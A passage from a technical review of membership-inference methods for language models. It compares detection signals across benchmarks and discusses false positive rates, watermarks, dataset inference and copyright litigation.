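A further check used four copies of the language model Olmo 3, each fine-tuned on a single task, instead of word counts. Detection reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on the task each copy was trained on, but averaged 0.498, about chance, on the other tasks. If members and non-members had differed in difficulty, the AUCs on those other tasks should also have differed from chance.

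The table averages the AUCs over the four tasks.

| Signal | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.529 |
| Lowercase | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.518 |
| Perplexity | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.514 |
| Min-K% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.514 |
| zlib | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.513 |
| Neighbours | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.512 |

The signals could detect training data only from supervised fine-tuning. Min-K%++ had the best single result, on general questions, with an AUC of 0.618 and 25% of members identified at a 5% false positive rate. The training objectives help explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the given answer. DPO changes only the relative probability of two answers, and reinforcement learning never trains the model to predict the question, which is the only text the signals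 score at that stage.

The scores may also understate the evidence of supervised fine-tuning because they cover each question together with its answer, while this kind of training usually computes the loss only on the answer. In that case, including the question adds variation in difficulty but little evidence of training.

### How scale and reference models change the result

*WildTrace* also includes smaller training runs, which help explain the higher AUCs in studies of fine-tuning. The next table shows the average AUC of Min-K% after supervised fine-tuning, with and without subtracting the Olmo 3 base model's score.

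| Training examples | Min-K% alone | With base model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2.15 million | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The reference model helped most at 100,000 examples, where the signal alone did no better than guessing. At full scale, it raised the score by only 0.02. Without the reference model, the score is slightly higher with 2.15 million examples than with 100,000, so the size of the training set can't be the only difference between the runs. The model trained on 10,000 examples made five passes over them, while the largest run made two.

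The choice of reference model mattered less than in Mattern and colleagues' experiments. At 100,000 examples, base models from the unrelated Qwen and Llama families gave AUCs of 0.72 to 0.73, about the same as the model the fine-tuning started from. This is probably because members and non-members came from the same tasks. Versions tuned as assistants usually did worse, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.73.

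That advantage disappears when the groups come from different tasks. With the model trained on 10,000 examples, perplexity separated non-member general questions from non-member code with an AUC of 0.908.

### Where the rankings agree

The average scores for Min-K% and perplexity differ by at most 0.02 on each of the three benchmarks. Min-K%'s larger lead on WikiMIA has not carried over to matched texts. *OLMo-Detect* and *WildTrace* both found detection close to chance for DPO.

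The ranking of Min-K%++ differs most between the benchmarks. It comes last of the seven signals in *OLMo-Detect*, 0.10 behind Min-K%, but first in *WildTrace*. *OLMo-Detect* suggests that standardising each token removes part of the membership signal. This fits the arithmetic in the section on Min-K%++, where a token's standardised value fell as the model became more certain of it. The loss would be greatest for strongly memorised text such as GSM8K, and Min-K%++ did trail Min-K% by the widest margin in mid-training. The models in *WildTrace* memorised much less, so the same problem may not have arisen.

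zlib has the highest overall score in *OLMo-Detect*, guesses in CheckMIABench and has no advantage over perplexity in *WildTrace*. Text length is one possible reason. Wang and colleagues scored training sequences of a fixed size, which removes zlib's bias towards long texts. *OLMo-Detect* equalises the average length of the two groups, but one group could still contain many short texts and a few very long ones. Ranking the texts by compressed size alone, without the model, would show whether this affected the result.

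Neither Gap-K% nor ETD, the entropy-corrected score, appears in any of the three benchmarks, so their reported gains have not yet been tested on matched members and non-members. On ordinary pre-training text, no signal in the tables above averaged more than 0.61. This is consistent with the results of Hayes and colleagues, whose attack with many reference models stayed below 0.7 after one pass.

### The signals side by side

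Most of the signals take little computation. In *Fast-MIA*, Takahashi and Ishihara (2026) counted the passes each method needs through a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Loss, zlib, Min-K% and DC-PDD need only one pass, which they can share, so a tester who has computed the loss can get the other three with little extra computation. Lowercasing takes two passes.

Where the table below gives two AUCs, the first is the pre-training average from *OLMo-Detect* and the second is the OLMo 7B result from Wang and colleagues. The figures for reference models come from other experiments, so they don't show how much better those signals would do on the same texts.

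| Signal | Inputs needed | Passes per text | Main assumption | Best-controlled AUC | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or perplexity | probability of each token in the text | 1 | all texts are equally difficult | 0.56; 0.505 | flags easy or repetitive text |
| zlib | token probabilities and a compressor | 1 | compressed size reflects difficulty | 0.59; 0.499 | favours long texts |
| Lowercase | token probabilities for two versions of the text | 2 | losing capitals hurts memorised text most | 0.58; not tested | flags unseen headlines and logs |
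| One reference model | token probabilities from both models | 1 per model | the reference finds the text as hard as the target would have without training on it | Banaei and colleagues: 0.767, with a nearly identical model | fails if the reference also trained on the text or is weak on its subject |
| LiRA | token probabilities and many models trained like the target | 1 per model | the models' scores for a text follow normal distributions | Hayes and colleagues: 0.55 to 0.70 after one pass | costs over a hundred training runs, and verdicts change between runs |
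| Neighbours | token probabilities and a word-swapping model | about 100 | an untrained model would find the copies as likely as the original | 0.55; not tested | flags unseen text full of names and dates |
| Min-K% | token probabilities | 1 | unseen text contains more very unlikely tokens | 0.57; 0.504 | flags unseen text in plain words |
| Min-K%++ | probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position | 1 | training makes the actual token stand out from its alternatives | 0.51; 0.490 | one typing error can dominate the score |
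| DC-PDD | token probabilities and word frequencies from a public corpus | 1 | confident predictions of rare words indicate training | 0.61; not tested | corrects only weakly for common words and depends on its cap |

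## From a score to a verdict on one text

Benchmarks measure how well a signal ranks thousands of texts, but an author or auditor usually wants a verdict on one. To conclude from its score that the text was in the training data, they need a threshold, the false positive rate at that threshold for texts of the same kind, and a prior, which is the probability of membership before seeing the score.

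### What a flag is worth

Suppose a threshold catches 8% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and one text in ten is a member. For 10,000 texts, the counts are:

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 920 | 8,910 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged texts are members, but a flag still raises the probability of membership from 10% to 47%. An unflagged text has a 9.4% chance of being a member, so a negative result barely changes the estimate.

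A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which here is 8. This raises a prior probability of 50% to 89%, and one of 1% to about 7%. An author and a developer will rarely agree on the prior, so an expert could report the factor of 8 and leave the prior to whoever decides the case.

That factor is reliable only if the false positive rate is accurate. If the true rate for this kind of text were 8% instead of 1%, a flag would be no evidence that the text was in the training data. Duan and colleagues found errors of that size when they applied thresholds set on new Wikipedia articles to older text. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for a judge, who has to fix one threshold although the right one depends on the model and the kind of text.

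Testing many texts and presenting only the suspicious ones makes a false positive more likely. A publisher who scores 100 unrelated articles at a 1% false positive rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one, even if the model trained on none of them.

### Why the false positive rate is hard to establish

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can put a limit on a test's false positive rate for a commercial model. They imagine a developer who collects a training set that includes the disputed text, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove the text before training. The false positive rate is the share of models trained without the text that the test would still flag. Measuring it directly means training the model many times without the text. Hayes and colleagues could do something similar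 with models of up to a billion parameters, but an outsider doesn't know a commercial model's other training data or exact training procedure, and wouldn't have the computing power to repeat the training.

Testers therefore keep the one model they have and score other texts that it didn't train on. This gives the false positive rate for those other texts, which can differ from the rate for the text being tested, as an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues shows. Suppose that half of all training runs without a certain text would give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. Flagging any text with a loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the first text in half of those runs, but a tester who checks this cut-off on the other texts would find no false positives.

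Other texts can stand in for retrained models if chance alone decided which text the author published. Suppose the author draws the text at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of candidates, and the draw has no influence on the model unless the model trains on the text. The tester later scores every candidate and claims membership only if the published one is among the $k$ most member-like. Then

$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

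For any model, at most $k$ candidates can rank in the top $k$, so a randomly drawn candidate is one of them with probability at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With 1,000 candidates and $k = 10$, this probability is at most 1%, however the developer trained the model.

Published texts rarely come from such a draw. Texts written after the model's training differ in date and subject from those it trained on. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff, as Meeus and colleagues did with arXiv papers, narrows that difference. But the developer may have collected its arXiv papers a year before the official cutoff, in which case none of the supposed members were in the training data. The official date may also be wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data is newer than its stated cutoff. The comparison also can't support a claim about older texts, which are the most likely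 to have spread across the web and been memorised.

The scores can still be useful even though this argument rules out a guaranteed error rate. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) show that an imperfect comparison set raises the false positive rate by at most $\delta$ if the scores' joint distribution differs from that of interchangeable texts by at most $\delta$ in the probability of any event. With a $\delta$ of 0.05, a nominal 1% rate could be as high as 6%, which would reduce the factor of 8 to 1.3. The tester can't measure $\delta$ for texts whose membership is in dispute, so they have to argue that it is small. Such an argument may be enough to justify further investigation, but it is a poor basis for telling a court that the test has a 1% false positive rate.

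### Held-back versions

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) suggest that writers compare a published chapter with their unpublished drafts, which no developer could have collected. A model that trained on the chapter should predict it better than the drafts.

But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and may be easier to predict for that reason alone. A deeper objection, from Zhang, Das and colleagues, is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. They imagine J. K. Rowling drawing her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". Even a model trained without any excerpts from the books would predict the "Harry Potter" version far more easily, because it would have trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

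The objection is strongest for famous works. Hardly anyone quotes or discusses an obscure blog post, so publishing it has little effect on other training data. For such a post, the difference in polish is the larger worry.

### Strings chosen at random

An author can meet the conditions of the proof by adding a meaningless random string to a page before publishing it, for example as hidden text in the page's code. Nobody will write about the string elsewhere. The tester later compares the model's loss on the string with its loss on new strings from the same generator. If the loss is lower on the published string than on all of 9,999 new ones, the probability of that happening without training on the string is one in 10,000.

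*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) uses this test and confirms that it is feasible on a model with 176 billion parameters. One version of the watermark inserts random characters, and another replaces ordinary letters with look-alikes that a human reader won't notice.

The hard part is getting the model to memorise the string. The traps in CroissantLLM, from *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), were hard to detect even after many repetitions. Developers may also remove exact copies when they delete duplicates. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes slightly varied copies that survive this step, but says that a developer who looks specifically for traps may be able to remove them. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports detection rates from 33% to 78%, depending on the model's size and how often the inserted material appears.

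Failing to detect one string doesn't weaken the evidence from detecting another, because the false positive rate is fixed in advance. But the method doesn't work for a book that its author published without such a string.

Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept watermarked text as proof of training. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the software that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. They cite work that detected such training when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. One author's work could make up 5% of a fine-tuning set, but not of a web-scale corpus.

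### Verbatim extraction

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, coincidence is a poor explanation. Zhang, Das and colleagues treat this as another ranking test, in which the passage must rank above every other plausible continuation. If all continuations were about equally likely beforehand, the false positive rate would be roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts for a 50-token passage, and each token has two plausible choices. There are about $10^{15}$ continuations, so the rate is about one in a trillion.

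The assumption fails for predictable text. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that isn't evidence that the sequence was in its training data. Extraction also can't identify the source of a passage that many websites quote, because the model could have learned it from any of them.

Unlike a loss score, extraction needs only the model's written output, so outsiders can try it on closed models. But it misses most members. Hayes and colleagues' highest-scoring texts, for example, were almost impossible to extract, so failing to extract a text is little evidence that the model didn't train on it.

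### Pooling weak scores over many texts

Authors and publishers often have many texts to check, and averaging their losses can reveal an effect too small to see in any one text. Let $d$ again be the effect of training and $s$ the spread of losses between texts. With $n$ suspect texts and $n$ comparison texts, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The next table uses Banaei and colleagues' values, $d = 0.0221$ and $s = 0.33$. At these values, the loss does little better than guessing on a single text.

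| Texts in each group | Expected difference, in standard errors | Chance of so large a difference without training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 4.74 | about one in a million |

The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model trained on none of the texts. It is not the probability that the accusation is wrong, which again depends on the prior.

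Maini and colleagues call their version of this approach dataset inference. It works as follows:

1. The author supplies the suspect texts and a private set of texts from the same source that the developer can't have seen. The tester splits each set into two parts, A and B.
2. The tester computes 52 membership scores for every text in part A, including the loss, zlib, Min-K% and comparisons with reference models and altered copies.
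3. A linear model learns which weighting of the scores best separates suspect from private texts in part A.
4. The tester applies this weighting to part B, with up to 1,000 texts per set, and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members on average.
5. The tester repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the p-values.

A combined p-value below 0.1 counts as detection. Ten identical p-values would each have to be as low as about 0.01 to reach this threshold.

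On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the method detected the training texts from all 20 parts of the Pile. For more than half of the parts, it needed only about 100 texts. Maini and colleagues also compared two halves of each validation set, which the model had not trained on, and found no false positives. Those checks used only 500 texts per side, so they were less likely to reveal a small bias.

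The p-values were often as low as $10^{-30}$. Under the normal model, getting that result with 1,000 texts per group requires the combined score to have an AUC of about 0.64 on single texts. Duan and colleagues measured AUCs below 0.6 for every signal they tried on most parts of the Pile. Either combining many scores helps a great deal, or the weighting also picked up differences between the two sets that were unrelated to training.

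### How pooling amplifies a small shift

The calculation does not distinguish training from other causes of the same shift. If the model trained on neither group, but the suspect texts were easier to predict by 0.0221 nats per token because of their topics, the expected differences in the table would be exactly the same. That shift would hardly affect the verdict on one text, but with 10,000 texts it would look like overwhelming evidence of training, and collecting more would only make the false conclusion seem more certain.

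Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, demonstrated this with 1,400 posts by a single blogger. They shuffled the posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them, and ran dataset inference on two groups of posts that were not in its training data. With five passages per post, a classifier using only the text could barely distinguish the groups (AUC 0.52). Dataset inference still gave a p-value of 0.002, a false positive for training. With ten or more passages per post, the p-value fell below 0.001.

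They blame differences in topic between posts. The t-test probably made the problem worse by treating passages from one post as independent. If 25 passages share a post and their scores have a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error is $\sqrt{1 + 24 \times 0.3} \approx 2.9$ times what the test assumes. A chance difference of one true standard error then looks like 2.9 standard errors, giving a p-value of 0.002. Treating each post as one observation would avoid this error.

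Zhao and colleagues instead replace the private texts with synthetic ones. They train a generator on part of the author's work and have it write new endings for passages from the rest. One classifier then tries to tell real endings from synthetic ones by their wording, and a second also uses the membership scores. Only an improvement from adding the scores counts as evidence of training. At a threshold of 0.05, the test gave the right answer for members and non-members in all 16 parts of the Pile tested, but at the original method's threshold of 0.1, four of the 16 non-member sets would have been false positives.

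An independent test found both methods unreliable for detecting benchmark contamination. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried them and a third method on 25 models and got 201 correct verdicts out of 335. The original dataset inference wrongly indicated that three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training questions of the MMLU and DROP benchmarks. The comparison texts were each benchmark's own test questions, which may differ from the training questions in difficulty or style.

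The synthetic version failed because its generator had too little training data. With 2,000 documents per set, the generated endings were so unconvincing that wording alone separated real from synthetic text with AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9. Only 12 of 32 verdicts on the Pile were correct. Training the generators on nearly all the available text raised that to 23.

### Detecting a collection without identifying its members

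Pooling can show only that a model trained on some of a collection. Niu and colleagues also tried to identify which documents it trained on. They split each arXiv paper into eight chunks, used labelled examples to combine several signals into a score for each chunk, and ranked every chunk against chunks from known non-members. Their final score gives extra weight to the few chunks that stand out most, in case the model memorised only part of a paper.

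On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the new score caught 15.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 7.4% for averaging the chunks and 4.2% for perplexity. If one in ten texts were members, a flag from perplexity would be right 32% of the time and a flag from the new score 63%. As with other classifiers fitted to labelled examples, part of the gain may be unrelated to whether the model was trained on the text.

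When half the papers in a collection were members, the pooled test detected training in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. But a list of individual suspects, drawn up so that on average at most 10% of its entries would be wrong, contained fewer than 10% of the members. The list has to meet a much stricter standard. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that Niu and colleagues use, a list of one suspect from 100 papers requires a p-value of 0.001 or less. Each p-value comes from ranking a paper among known non-members, so the tester needs at least 999 non-members to reach that level. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses rank-based p-values to limit the share of wrongly identified texts.

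The guarantee again depends on suitable comparison texts. Niu and colleagues found that, on medical questions and answers, when few of the suspect texts were members, including too many long answers among the known non-members pushed the share of false entries above the 10% limit.

Other researchers have adapted dataset inference to models that return only text. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection and measures how much its output on the rest changes. The change is larger for data the model had already trained on. This method requires the developer to let customers fine-tune the model.

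### Audits and court cases in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent audit of a commercial model used DE-COP, a method that asks a model to pick the original passage from a set of paraphrases and doesn't use a likelihood score. In April 2025, the AI Disclosures Project (2025) announced the audit, which tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from the publisher O'Reilly Media. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, by Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, reports an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o on paywalled text. Tim O'Reilly, who co-wrote the paper, founded the publisher. An AUC can't establish that OpenAI trained on any particular book.

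In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's use of books for training did not violate copyright law. Ertan and colleagues write that the court relied on documents and the company's own admissions, without technical analysis of the model. They expect technical evidence to matter more when a developer admits nothing. But they found that likelihood scores weaken when a developer paraphrases texts before training on them, and concluded that the scores are not enough on their own for copyright auditing.

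In *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders*, Morgante (2025) connects the difficulty of proving what is in a secret dataset with a federal judge's decision that August to dismiss a direct infringement claim brought by a group of authors.

Lawyers in California have since argued over a different kind of technical evidence, the use of one language model to judge what another has memorised. Mealey's *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (2026) reports that in July 2026, defendants in a case over the Mosaic models asked a judge to reject a witness who had put the question to ChatGPT. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that in August, a proposed class of authors defended an expert who had used a language model for testing, arguing that his method easily met the standard for admission.
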